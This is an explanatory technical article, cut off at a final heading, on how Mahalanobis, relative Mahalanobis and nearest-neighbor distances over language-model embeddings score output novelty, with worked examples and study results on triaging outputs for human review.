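# Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distances on language-model embeddings

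## What does it mean to score a model's output by its distance from known text?

A language model produces text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token it reads or writes into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts of a similar kind tend to have similar vectors. A novelty score uses this tendency to measure how far a new text's vector is from those of a collection of known texts, with a higher score meaning a greater distance. Researchers first developed such scores for image classifiers, to recognize pictures unlike those in the training data, and later applied them to text.

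Practical interest in these distances comes from a shortage of human readers. Some of the best records of that shortage come from code review, in which a programmer reads a colleague's changes before they enter a product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output of code changes with AI. When the company reached that goal after ten months, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment, although the rates of reverted and repaired changes stayed flat. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational company. Of those who answered the question, 56% found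 it harder to keep up with review than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Few let a machine choose what they read; among developers who used AI in their reviewing, 13% let it rank whole changes by priority.

A team that can read only one in five of a model's outputs could choose them at random. It could also read the outputs that least resemble anything it has already checked, since the earlier checks give the least assurance about those. A novelty score automates the second method.

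### From a text to one vector

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state, which usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. The hidden state depends on neighboring tokens as well as the token itself, so "bank" has different hidden states in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

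A text of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states at each layer, but comparing texts requires a single vector for each. The usual method is to average the hidden states. If a text had three tokens with hidden states (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2), its embedding would be their average, (2, 2). Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged the final-layer hidden states of summarization and translation models. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, used the last token's hidden state instead. In a model that processes text from left to right, only that hidden state can depend on every token. However, Liu, Zhan and colleagues caution that training specializes such hidden states for predicting the next token.

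Either method can score a user's prompt or the model's answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish uncertainty measures that score a query alone from those that score a query together with a particular answer. An operator can use the prompt's embedding to decline an unusual request before the model writes anything. But that embedding is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cannot separate good answers from bad ones. The answer's embedding can differ between good and bad answers, though it also depends on the prompt, because the model computes the answer's hidden states from the prompt's tokens too.

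### What counts as known

The reference set is the collection of texts whose embeddings define what counts as familiar. Someone has to choose a collection narrower than the model's full training data because, according to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of protective measures, training corpora are so large that it is difficult to define what they leave out. The standard definition of out-of-distribution detection, as given in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), leaves it to the application to determine which distribution counts as in-distribution.

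Ren and colleagues used 10,000 training examples from XSum, a dataset of BBC News articles with short summaries, on which they had also trained their summarizer. To score outputs, they embedded the dataset's summaries rather than the model's own, so "known" text meant the kind of text the model should have written. A team with a backlog of outputs might prefer to use the ones it has already approved.

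The score is only meaningful relative to the chosen reference text. A court judgment scores high against BBC summaries and low against a collection of judgments. Distance from a corpus also captures only part of what people mean by novelty. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) used the model's pretraining data as the corpus and had a human labeler pick the more novel or creative answer in each of 149 pairs. The labeler's choice matched the distance measure in 83% of pairs. This is well above the 50% expected by chance, but it comes from one labeler and from two models whose novelty scores the researchers expected to be very different.

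Three scores turn an embedding and a reference set into a number:

- The Mahalanobis score measures how far the embedding lies from the center of the reference set, and counts a step as longer in directions in which the reference embeddings vary little.
- The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts from this the same kind of distance to a broader background collection, so that a text far from everything does not score high on that ground alone.
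- The k-nearest-neighbor distance does without a center and measures how far away the k-th closest member of the reference set is, for some chosen number k such as 10.

### Near and far sources

Researchers usually test these scores on texts from a second source, which they call out-of-distribution, or OOD. The choice of second source matters. For the summarizer that Ren and colleagues trained on BBC articles, news from CNN and the Daily Mail is near-OOD because it covers similar topics in a different house style, while transcripts of casual chats are far-OOD because they are a different kind of document.

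The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD is a matter of judgment. Liu and colleagues use near-OOD only for texts from the same domain as the reference set that belong to a category it lacks. In their example, "I would like to make a transfer" is familiar and "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD. Their far-OOD example pairs sentences from film reviews with questions such as "Who was the first American in space?". Far-OOD text is easier to detect under either definition. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), distance methods commonly detect far samples without difficulty but give near ones scores much like those of familiar samples.

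OOD describes where a text comes from, not how rare it is. A BBC report on a curling dispute may be the only one of its kind in a BBC reference set and still belong to the same source, whereas a chat about football is out-of-distribution even if the set is full of football reports. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and argue that feature-based methods conflate a large distance with a different source. The score depends only on the embedding, so if the curling report and the chat are equally far from the reference set, no threshold can separate them.

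### Two ways to grade a score

Suppose 20 familiar texts receive the scores 1 through 20, and ten out-of-distribution texts receive 12.5, 16.5, 18.5 and seven scores above 20.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The 10 OOD texts and 20 familiar texts here form 200 pairs. The first three OOD texts score higher than 12, 16 and 18 familiar texts, and the other seven score higher than all 20, so the OOD text scores higher in 186 pairs and the AUROC is 0.93. AUROC is 1.0 for a perfect score, 0.5 for a score that carries no information, and below 0.5 when familiar texts tend to score higher than OOD texts.

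FPR95, a false positive rate, is the fraction of OOD texts that score below the one threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar texts. Here that threshold accepts 19 of the 20 familiar texts, and three of the ten OOD texts score below it, so FPR95 is 0.30. A lower value is better.

AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Liu and colleagues, who call FPR95 "FAR@95", embedded banking requests with LLaMA-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter language model, and applied the Mahalanobis score. The AUROC of 0.896 looks respectable, but the FPR95 was 0.568, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar requests also accepted more than half of the unfamiliar ones. In their film-review test, which used far-OOD texts, the same model and score gave an AUROC of 0.991 and an FPR95 of 0.

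The AUROC of a distance score can also depend a lot on which text is embedded. When Ren and colleagues embedded the input articles, the Mahalanobis score separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.651. When they embedded the model's summaries instead, the AUROC was 0.944. They suggest that this is because a failing summarizer writes repetitive or irrelevant text, which looks very unlike the reference summaries. The gap between input and output scores was much smaller in translation.

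Changing the distance formula cannot fix some failures, because the embedding lacks the information needed to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The training task did not require the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

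### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

Perplexity is another possible way to score a model's output. The model already assigns a probability to each token it writes, and perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for the whole text, which is low when the tokens were easy to predict. An operator could send the high-perplexity outputs to a reviewer.

Strange text can be easy for a language model to predict. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) report in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that models which generate data piece by piece, as language models do, can assign a higher likelihood to abnormal samples than to normal ones, even though they were never trained on the abnormal kind. Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs,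 which may label an airplane with high confidence because the airplane shares a feature that separates the two animals. The network's confidence only reflects the choice between cat and dog, since it cannot answer "neither".

The BBC summarizer behaved similarly. Its perplexity was, if anything, lower on the CNN and Daily Mail material than on the BBC's. A common failure on CNN articles was to write "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. That stock sentence is plausibly easy to predict, but it is worthless as a summary. It is also unlike the BBC summaries in the reference set, so a distance score could detect it.

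### Novel, wrong and harmful

The output in that example was both unusual and bad, but novelty, error and harm are separate properties. Whether an output is novel depends on the reference set, whether it is wrong depends on the facts and the task, and whether it is harmful depends on what happens when somebody uses it.

A model that summarizes clinic letters may write a dose ten times too high in routine wording. The sentence resembles hundreds of approved sentences, and averaging hides the error further, because each hidden state contributes one two-hundredth of the embedding of a 200-token summary. The same model may correctly summarize a letter about a disease that no earlier letter mentioned, and that summary could easily receive the highest distance score of the week. A well-written fraudulent email can consist entirely of familiar phrases.

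Errors also depend on the particular model, whereas novelty need not. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats detecting a model's mistakes as a separate task, called out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct, so replacing the model changes the scope even when the inputs come from the same source.

Ren and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate summaries from one to five, then compared the ratings with each summary's relative Mahalanobis score, a measure of novelty. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. Across a mixture of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail, Reddit and chat material, lower novelty correlated with higher quality (τ = 0.385). Within the BBC material alone, which was the summarizer's own domain, τ was 0.053 for novelty and 0.256 for perplexity,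 so the model's confidence was the better guide to quality there. The novelty score mostly reflected which source a summary came from, and the summarizer did worse on the other sources.

Results on false statements are even less encouraging. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the Mahalanobis score was at best about as good as chance at detecting content fabricated by Mistral-7B-Instruct, with AUROCs between 0.24 and 0.52 on four tasks.

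The study closest to a reviewer's actual problem comes from classical philology. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three language models translate 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, and ranked the passages by novelty. His index is related to the distance scores but uses no embeddings. It combines rare words, rare letter sequences, the scarcity of stock formulas and the lack of similar passages elsewhere. Three stronger models judged a sample of the translations against a human translation, and from their verdicts he estimated that 2.9% of all translations contained a major error. An expert who read the most novel 20% would find 48.7% of those errors, compared with about 20% for a random fifth, but 76.2% of the translations read would contain no error at all.

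## How does the Mahalanobis score work?

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced his distance in 1936, while working on how to compare skulls by their measurements. The distance gives more weight to differences in measurements that vary little from skull to skull. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to the internal vectors of image classifiers. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) then used the same formula on text embeddings.

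### From class means to a score

The method starts from a reference set of texts with class labels, such as bank requests labeled "transfer" or "balance". It has four steps, where z is an embedding, t is a class and N is the number of texts in the reference set.

1. Average the embeddings in each class to get the class mean, μₜ.
2. Subtract from every reference embedding the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix from all these deviations: Σ = (1/N) × the sum of (z − μₜ)(z − μₜ)ᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each embedding entry, and the rest of the matrix records how pairs of entries vary together.
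3. For a new embedding, compute the squared distance to every class mean: (z − μₜ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₜ). Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ is the counterpart of dividing by a variance.
4. Take the smallest of these distances as the score.

Suppose embeddings had only two entries. Four transfer requests have the embeddings (0, 1), (4, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 2), so their mean is (2, 1). Four balance requests have the embeddings (8, 5), (12, 5), (10, 4) and (10, 6), so their mean is (10, 5). Within each class, the first entry has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 0.5, and the two do not vary together. A new request at (6, 2) has a distance of 4²/2 + 1²/0.5 = 10 to the transfer mean and 4²/2 + 3²/0.5 = 26 to the balance mean, so its score is the smaller distance, 10. A request at (2, 4) is closer to the transfer mean in a straight line than the first request, but its score is higher, 3²/0.5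 = 18, because it differs from that mean only in the second entry, which varies less.

Taking the smallest distance makes sense if each class forms a compact cluster. Podolskiy and colleagues checked this in RoBERTa, a transformer they had fine-tuned to sort requests into 150 classes. On average, requests had a similarity of 0.96 to their own class mean, where 1 is the maximum, and the means of different classes had a similarity of 0 to one another.

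The second step assumes that every class varies in the same way. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) describe the shared covariance as a weighted average of the classes' own covariances. If 300 texts in one class have a variance of 1 along some direction and 100 texts in another have a variance of 5, the shared variance is 2. A text one standard deviation from its class mean then adds 0.5 to the score in the first class and 2.5 in the second, although both texts are equally typical of their class. Müller and Hein found that variance differs markedly between classes in some strong image classifiers.

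Lee and colleagues justified the assumption by a link to softmax, the function most classifiers use to turn an embedding into class probabilities. If the embeddings of each class followed a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class, the class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. They inferred that a trained classifier's embeddings might follow such Gaussians. This is only suggestive, because other distributions can also produce softmax probabilities.

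The same derivation shows how the score can detect an unfamiliar text that can't be detected from the class probabilities alone. The probabilities depend only on how common each class is and on the differences between the distances to the class means. In the example, a request at (−98, 1) has a distance of 5,000 to the transfer mean and 5,864 to the balance mean. Because the difference is so large, the Gaussian model would label it a transfer request with near certainty, even though its score of 5,000 shows that it resembles neither class.

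Lee and colleagues first trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, and used photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. The basic score reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's highest class probability, but its FPR95 was still 0.455. They reached their best AUROC, 0.991, by slightly altering each image's pixels before scoring and using a weighted combination of scores from several layers. They tuned both steps on a sample that included 1,000 of the house-number images. When they tuned on deliberately distorted CIFAR-10 images instead, the AUROC was 0.955, which is a fairer guide for anyone who cannot collect OOD images in advance.

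The reference set can grow without retraining. To add a class, Lee and colleagues compute its mean and average its covariance into the shared one.

### Text without classes

Summaries, translations and answers to open questions usually have no class labels. In the summarization study, Ren and colleagues therefore fitted one mean μ and one covariance matrix Σ to all the reference embeddings, which gives the score (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). They fitted these separately for input articles and for reference summaries. Podolskiy and colleagues describe this distance to a single center as the option for text without labels.

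Without classes, the score can be low even in a gap in the reference set. In the banking example, the mean of all eight requests is (6, 3). A new request there scores 0, the lowest possible value, although no reference request is nearby. With the two class means, it scores 16. *Rainproof* (2022) presents this as the main drawback of the Mahalanobis score for text generation, because plots of a translation model's hidden states showed several separate clusters.

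Ignoring class labels need not lower the AUROC much. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and house numbers with a single Gaussian fitted without class labels, and the AUROC was 0.939, the same as with labels. Across their wider set of image tests, which also used the two additions, the scores with and without labels were usually within a point of each other when they tuned and tested on the same OOD source. When the two sources differed, either version could win by a wide margin.

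### The Gaussian behind the score

The score is a disguised probability. A Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ in d dimensions assigns every embedding a density p(z), and the negative logarithm of that density is

−log p(z) = (d/2) log 2π + ½ log |Σ| + ½ MD(z),

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of its overall spread, and MD(z) is the Mahalanobis score. The first two terms are the same for every text. Ranking texts by their Mahalanobis score therefore ranks them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian.

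With several classes, the Mahalanobis distance can replace the log-likelihood only if the classes share a covariance. Otherwise the determinant can differ between classes, and the full log-likelihood is needed, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains. Suppose, in one dimension, that class A has a variance of 1 and class B a variance of 100. A text 2 units from A's mean and 10 units from B's has squared distances of 4 and 1, so B looks closer. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood is half the squared distance plus half the natural logarithm of the variance. This is 2.0 for A and 2.8 for B, so the text is more likely under A.

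*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) fits a Gaussian to the embeddings at each layer of a language model. Its reason, a standard one, is that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. This makes the Gaussian a sensible default but doesn't show that embeddings are Gaussian, and the same work notes that they sometimes are not.

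### One direction at a time

The matrix formula becomes easier to interpret as a sum. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the reference embeddings vary without correlation. The variance along each one is its eigenvalue, λᵢ. If yᵢ is how far a new embedding lies from the mean along direction i, the score for a 768-dimensional embedding is

MD(z) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y₇₆₈²/λ₇₆₈.

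Each term is the squared distance between the text and the mean in that direction, measured in standard deviations. A shift of 1 along a direction with variance 0.01 is ten standard deviations and adds 1²/0.01 = 100 to the score. A shift of 10 along a direction with variance 100 is one standard deviation and adds 10²/100 = 1.

Directions of tiny variance might contain only noise, in which case this weighting would be a mistake. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier by sorting its 512 directions by variance and separating the top nine, which accounted for about 70% of the variance, from the other 503. A simple classifier that used only the top nine was right 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512. One that used only the other 503 was right 20.5% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. For detecting house numbers, however, the other 503 worked better than the top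 nine.

| Directions in the score | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.939 |
| The 9 with the largest variance | 0.881 |
| The other 503 | 0.941 |
| All 512, without dividing by variance | 0.893 |

The low-variance directions accounted for all of the score's ability to detect the house numbers, even though they were nearly useless for telling the ten classes apart. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the unfamiliar images spread out more than the familiar ones along these directions. In principle, the same reasoning applies to text. If every reference summary is in English, a direction that separates English from French will have almost no variance in the reference set, and a French summary will stand out along it.

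### What a familiar text should score

A raw score such as 800 needs a benchmark to be interpretable, and the Gaussian model provides one. If an embedding comes from the fitted Gaussian, each term yᵢ²/λᵢ is the square of a standard normal variable and has mean 1 and variance 2. The terms are independent, so their sum follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 768, the mean is 768 and the standard deviation is about 39, and 95% of familiar texts should score below about 834.

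Ordinary texts don't lie near the center of the Gaussian, even though the mean is its densest point and has a score of 0. A text that scored 300 would be about 12 standard deviations below the benchmark. A rule that flags only high scores would pass it as exceptionally familiar, although under the model it is nearly as unusual as a text that scores 1,236.

Because the score sums over directions, it detects a small shift in every direction much better than a large shift in one. Suppose unfamiliar texts are shifted from the mean by an extra five standard deviations in one direction and are ordinary in the other 767. The shift adds 25 to their expected score, which is less than the benchmark standard deviation of 39 for familiar texts, and the AUROC would be only about 0.67. A shift of half a standard deviation in every direction adds 768 × 0.25 = 192 and gives an AUROC above 0.99.

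Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found such a failure in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Their familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and their near-OOD images from CIFAR-10. The two sets differed clearly only in the 120 directions of largest variance. They had similar distances in the remaining directions, which contributed so much to the total distance that the AUROC was only 0.750. So low-variance directions helped detect house numbers but made it harder to detect other photographs of objects and animals. Nobody can know in advance which case an unfamiliar text will resemble.

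### Too many dimensions for the reference set

These calculations assume the mean and covariance are known, but both have to be estimated from the reference set, and the covariance matrix is large. It has 295,296 distinct entries in 768 dimensions and about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-7B's hidden states.

With too few reference texts, the covariance matrix has no inverse. Two points lie on a line and three lie on a plane, and in general n embeddings vary in at most n − 1 directions around their mean. The matrix's rank, which is the number of directions with nonzero variance, is therefore at most n − 1. With 1,000 texts and 4,096-dimensional embeddings, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of 0, and the score would have to divide by it. This is the main practical argument for sharing a covariance matrix between classes, since the estimate then uses all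 their texts.

An estimated covariance matrix can be invertible and still be badly wrong. If the true variance were 1 in all 768 directions, the smallest variance estimated from 1,000 reference texts would be about 0.015, so a step of length 1 in that direction would add about 65 to the score instead of 1. The reference texts would still average exactly 768, because the matrix is computed from their deviations. Under the Gaussian model, new texts from the same source would average d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2) for d dimensions and n reference texts, which is about 3,340 for n = 1,000 and 832 for n = 10,000. Even with 10,000 reference texts, the theoretical threshold of 834 would reject nearly half of new familiar texts. The threshold should therefore be set on familiar texts that were not used for fitting.

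When the covariance matrix has no inverse, a common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which *Igeood* (2022) gives as the usual substitute when computing the score of Lee and colleagues. The pseudoinverse inverts the nonzero variances and gives the other directions a weight of zero. The score can then be computed, but differences between a text and the reference set in the 3,097 directions with zero variance don't raise it.

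Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much estimating the covariance from few examples hurts detection on requests to a voice assistant. They trained RoBERTa on five examples of each of 12 kinds of request, then computed the covariance from those 60 examples. AUROC was 0.850 and FPR95 was 0.754. When they kept the same network and computed the covariance from about 30,000 examples, AUROC rose to 0.989 and FPR95 fell to 0.049. Most of the failure therefore came from the covariance estimate rather than the embeddings. Detection improved steeply up to 400 examples and modestly after that, even though a 768-dimensional covariance matrix estimated from 400 examples is not invertible.

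#### Shrinkage

Extra examples are often unavailable, and shrinkage is a remedy that does not need them. It mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ(shrunk) = (1 − α) Σ + α v I,

where v is the average of the estimated variances, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction then has some variance, so the inverse exists. With α = 0.1 and an average variance of 1, an estimated variance of 0 becomes 0.1 and one of 100 becomes 90.1. A variance of 0.01 becomes 0.109, so the shift of 1 that added 100 to the score now adds about 9. If the 0.01 was an artifact of a small sample, this is a correction. If it was real, shrinkage has discarded some of the information that made the score sensitive.

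Talur and colleagues compared the ordinary estimate, with a pseudoinverse where necessary, against shrinkage with α = 0.1.

| Dataset of requests | Examples behind the covariance | AUROC, ordinary estimate | AUROC, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS, 5 classes | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
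| CLINC150, 150 classes | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

The datasets differ in more than size, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the number of classes within CLINC150. Shrinkage was far ahead with few classes, and the gap closed as classes were added. The score with shrinkage had only a small lead over methods that ignore distance. On ROSTD with 12 classes, a score computed from the classifier's outputs alone reached 0.939.

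The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data by minimizing the expected squared error between the shrunk matrix and the true one. In these tests it did about as well as the fixed value. A more accurate matrix does not guarantee better detection, though, because the error that the method minimizes does not depend on unfamiliar texts.

#### Dimension reduction

The other remedy is to project every embedding onto fewer directions, such as the 100 with the largest variance in the reference set, and compute the score there. A thousand texts are enough to estimate a usable 100-dimensional covariance matrix, which has 5,050 distinct entries instead of 8.4 million.

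Discarding directions can make detection worse, depending on which ones are discarded. In the test with house numbers, keeping only the top nine lowered the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.881, below the 0.893 of a distance that does not divide by variance. With CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, where the signal lay in the top 120 directions, discarding the rest would have removed mostly noise. The number of directions to keep is therefore another setting to choose, and the best value depends on the unfamiliar data.

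With a small reference set, dropping or shrinking the low-variance directions does less harm than the house-number test suggests. The classifier in that test had 50,000 training images for 512 dimensions, or nearly 100 per dimension, so Kamoi and Kobayashi could estimate even very small variances well. A team with 1,000 approved outputs and 4,096-dimensional embeddings has about one text for every four dimensions, so it cannot measure the low-variance directions that made the score effective in the test.

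## What does subtracting a background distance change?

Dropping directions from the Mahalanobis score helps only if the operator drops the right ones. In 2021, Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis score, which keeps every direction and subtracts a background distance. The subtraction largely cancels the terms from directions in which familiar and unfamiliar texts look alike. The score has no setting to tune and needs no OOD examples.

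### The relative score as a likelihood ratio

The original version requires a reference set with class labels. The operator computes the class means μₜ and the shared covariance Σ as before, then fits a background Gaussian to the same texts with the labels ignored. This gives one overall mean, μ₀, and one pooled covariance, Σ₀, which measures deviations from μ₀ instead of from the class means. The background distance of an embedding z is

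MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

The relative score for class t is RMDₜ(z) = MDₜ(z) − MD₀(z), and the final score is the smallest of these over all classes. Because the background distance MD₀(z) is the same for every class, the final score equals the ordinary Mahalanobis score minus MD₀(z).

In the banking example, the overall mean is (6, 3). With the labels ignored, the two entries have variances of 18 and 4.5 and a covariance of 8. The request at (6, 2), whose Mahalanobis score was 10, has a background distance of 18/17, or about 1.1, so its relative score is 8.9.

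The subtraction has a probabilistic meaning. Each distance is part of a Gaussian log-density, and subtracting one log-density from the other gives

RMDₜ(z) = 2 log [p₀(z) / pₜ(z)] + log |Σ₀| − log |Σ|,

where pₜ is the density of class t and p₀ that of the background. The last two terms are the same for every text and every class. Ranking texts by their relative score therefore ranks them by how much more probable they are under the background than under the likeliest class. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, write out the same identity with the sign reversed.

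The constant matters if you use zero as a threshold, because the two densities are equal when the relative score is log |Σ₀| − log |Σ|. In the banking example, this is log 17, or about 2.8.

### What the subtraction fixed in 2021

Ren and colleagues first tested the relative score on the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 failure described in the previous section. Subtracting the background distance reduced the contributions of all but the 120 highest-variance directions to nearly zero and raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. Keeping only the highest-variance directions gave at most 0.797, with 76 directions, but finding that cutoff required trying every one against the OOD images. The classifier's highest class probability, which uses no distance, reached 0.801, so the relative score improved on the Mahalanobis score but was only slightly better than the simplest alternative.

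A simulation isolates the effect of subtracting the background distance. Its points had 1,024 entries and came from two classes, with means of −1 and 1 in the first entry and identical distributions in the other 1,023. The standard deviation was 0.25 throughout. The unfamiliar points had a mean of −3 or 3 in the first entry, eight standard deviations from the nearest class. This shift adds 64 to the Mahalanobis score, but the other entries make the score vary by about 45 from one point to the next, and the AUROC was only 0.831. With the relative score, the AUROC was 1.0. The other entries have nearly the same fitted mean and variance with or without the labels, so their terms nearly cancel. In the first entry, the variance is 0.0625 within a class and 1.0625 when the classes are pooled, so an unfamiliar point keeps a relative score of about 56, while familiar points average about 0.

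The gain on real data depended on whether the network had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the labeled reference set. Ren and colleagues compared pretrained networks before and after fine-tuning, including BERT on the 150 classes of requests in CLINC.

| Familiar data and network | MD before fine-tuning | RMD before fine-tuning | MD after fine-tuning | RMD after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
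| CLINC requests, BERT | 0.755 | 0.920 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100 images, vision transformer | 0.672 | 0.799 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| Bacterial DNA, BERT-style model | 0.485 | 0.604 | 0.559 | 0.720 |

After fine-tuning, subtracting the background distance no longer helped on requests or images. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning makes most of the embedding's directions useful for telling classes apart, and so removes the disruptive ones that the subtraction was meant to cancel.

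Fine-tuning pulls the texts of a class together and pushes the classes apart, so subtracting the background distance hardly changes the score in directions that separate the classes. Suppose that the variance along one such direction is 1 within a class and 101 when the classes are pooled. For a text 10 units from its class mean and 20 units from the overall mean, this direction adds 10²/1 = 100 to the Mahalanobis score and 20²/101, or about 4, to the background distance. Subtraction leaves about 96. The uninformative directions still add noise to the Mahalanobis score, but after fine-tuning the noise no longer hides differences of this size.

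The DNA test was an exception in that the Mahalanobis score got worse as training went on. With a convolutional network, the score's AUROC fell from 0.662 at step 50,000 to 0.531 at step 500,000, although the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with the accuracy and then leveled off.

Newer studies of image models support the 2021 results. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested many pretrained networks with the ImageNet photograph collection as the familiar data. The relative score beat the ordinary one in most settings, with the largest gains on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. In tests by Linderman and colleagues, the relative score raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.589 to 0.802 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.790 to 0.800 for ImageNet. The only evidence on text in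 this comparison is still the 2021 BERT row, and BERT is very small by current standards.

### At most K − 1 directions

With a pooled background, the cancellation is exact in most directions, and it is possible to work out which ones. The pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

Σ₀ = Σ + B, where B = the sum over classes of (Nₜ/N)(μₜ − μ₀)(μₜ − μ₀)ᵀ,

and Nₜ is the number of texts in class t. This holds because a text's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its class mean plus the class mean's deviation from the overall mean. The cross terms vanish, since the deviations within a class average to zero. Σ is the within-class covariance and B is the between-class covariance.

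With K classes, B is computed from the K vectors μₜ − μ₀. These vectors sum to zero when weighted by class size, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions.

Now rescale the embeddings so that the within-class variance is 1 in every direction and there are no correlations within classes. It is then possible to choose perpendicular axes along which the between-class variances are b₁, b₂ and so on, at most K − 1 of them above zero. If yᵢ is the new text's position along axis i and mₜᵢ is that of the class mean, both measured from the overall mean, then

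RMDₜ(z) = the sum over i of [(yᵢ − mₜᵢ)² − yᵢ²/(1 + bᵢ)].

Along an axis with bᵢ = 0, all the class means coincide with the overall mean, so mₜᵢ = 0 and the term is yᵢ² − yᵢ² = 0, however large yᵢ is. Only the axes along which the class means differ contribute to the relative distance, and there are at most K − 1 of them.

Because the banking example has two classes, its relative score depends only on the first entry plus twice the second. That sum is 10 for the requests at (6, 2) and (2, 4), so both have a relative score of 8.9, although their Mahalanobis scores were 10 and 18. A request at (22, −9) has a Mahalanobis score of 400, far beyond anything in the reference set, but its relative score is −0.9, the same as for a request exactly at the transfer mean.

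For the 150 classes of CLINC and BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings, at most 149 directions affect the relative score and at least 619 cancel. With only three classes, such as letters, emails and reports, at most two directions would remain. The 2021 simulation succeeded because the unfamiliar points moved along the one entry that separated the two classes. If they had moved the same distance along the second entry, the Mahalanobis AUROC would still have been about 0.83, but the relative score would have been at chance.

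The remaining directions also get different weights. Far from the class means, the term for axis i grows like bᵢ/(1 + bᵢ) times yᵢ². A direction with a between-class variance of bᵢ = 0.1 keeps 9% of the weight it had in the Mahalanobis score, and one with bᵢ = 10 keeps 91%.

The exact result requires fewer classes than dimensions. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 768-dimensional embeddings, no direction has to cancel completely. The result also requires both covariances to come from the same texts without separate adjustments. Shrinking Σ and Σ₀ separately, for instance, gives the canceled directions a small weight again.

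#### When the cancellation is reasonable

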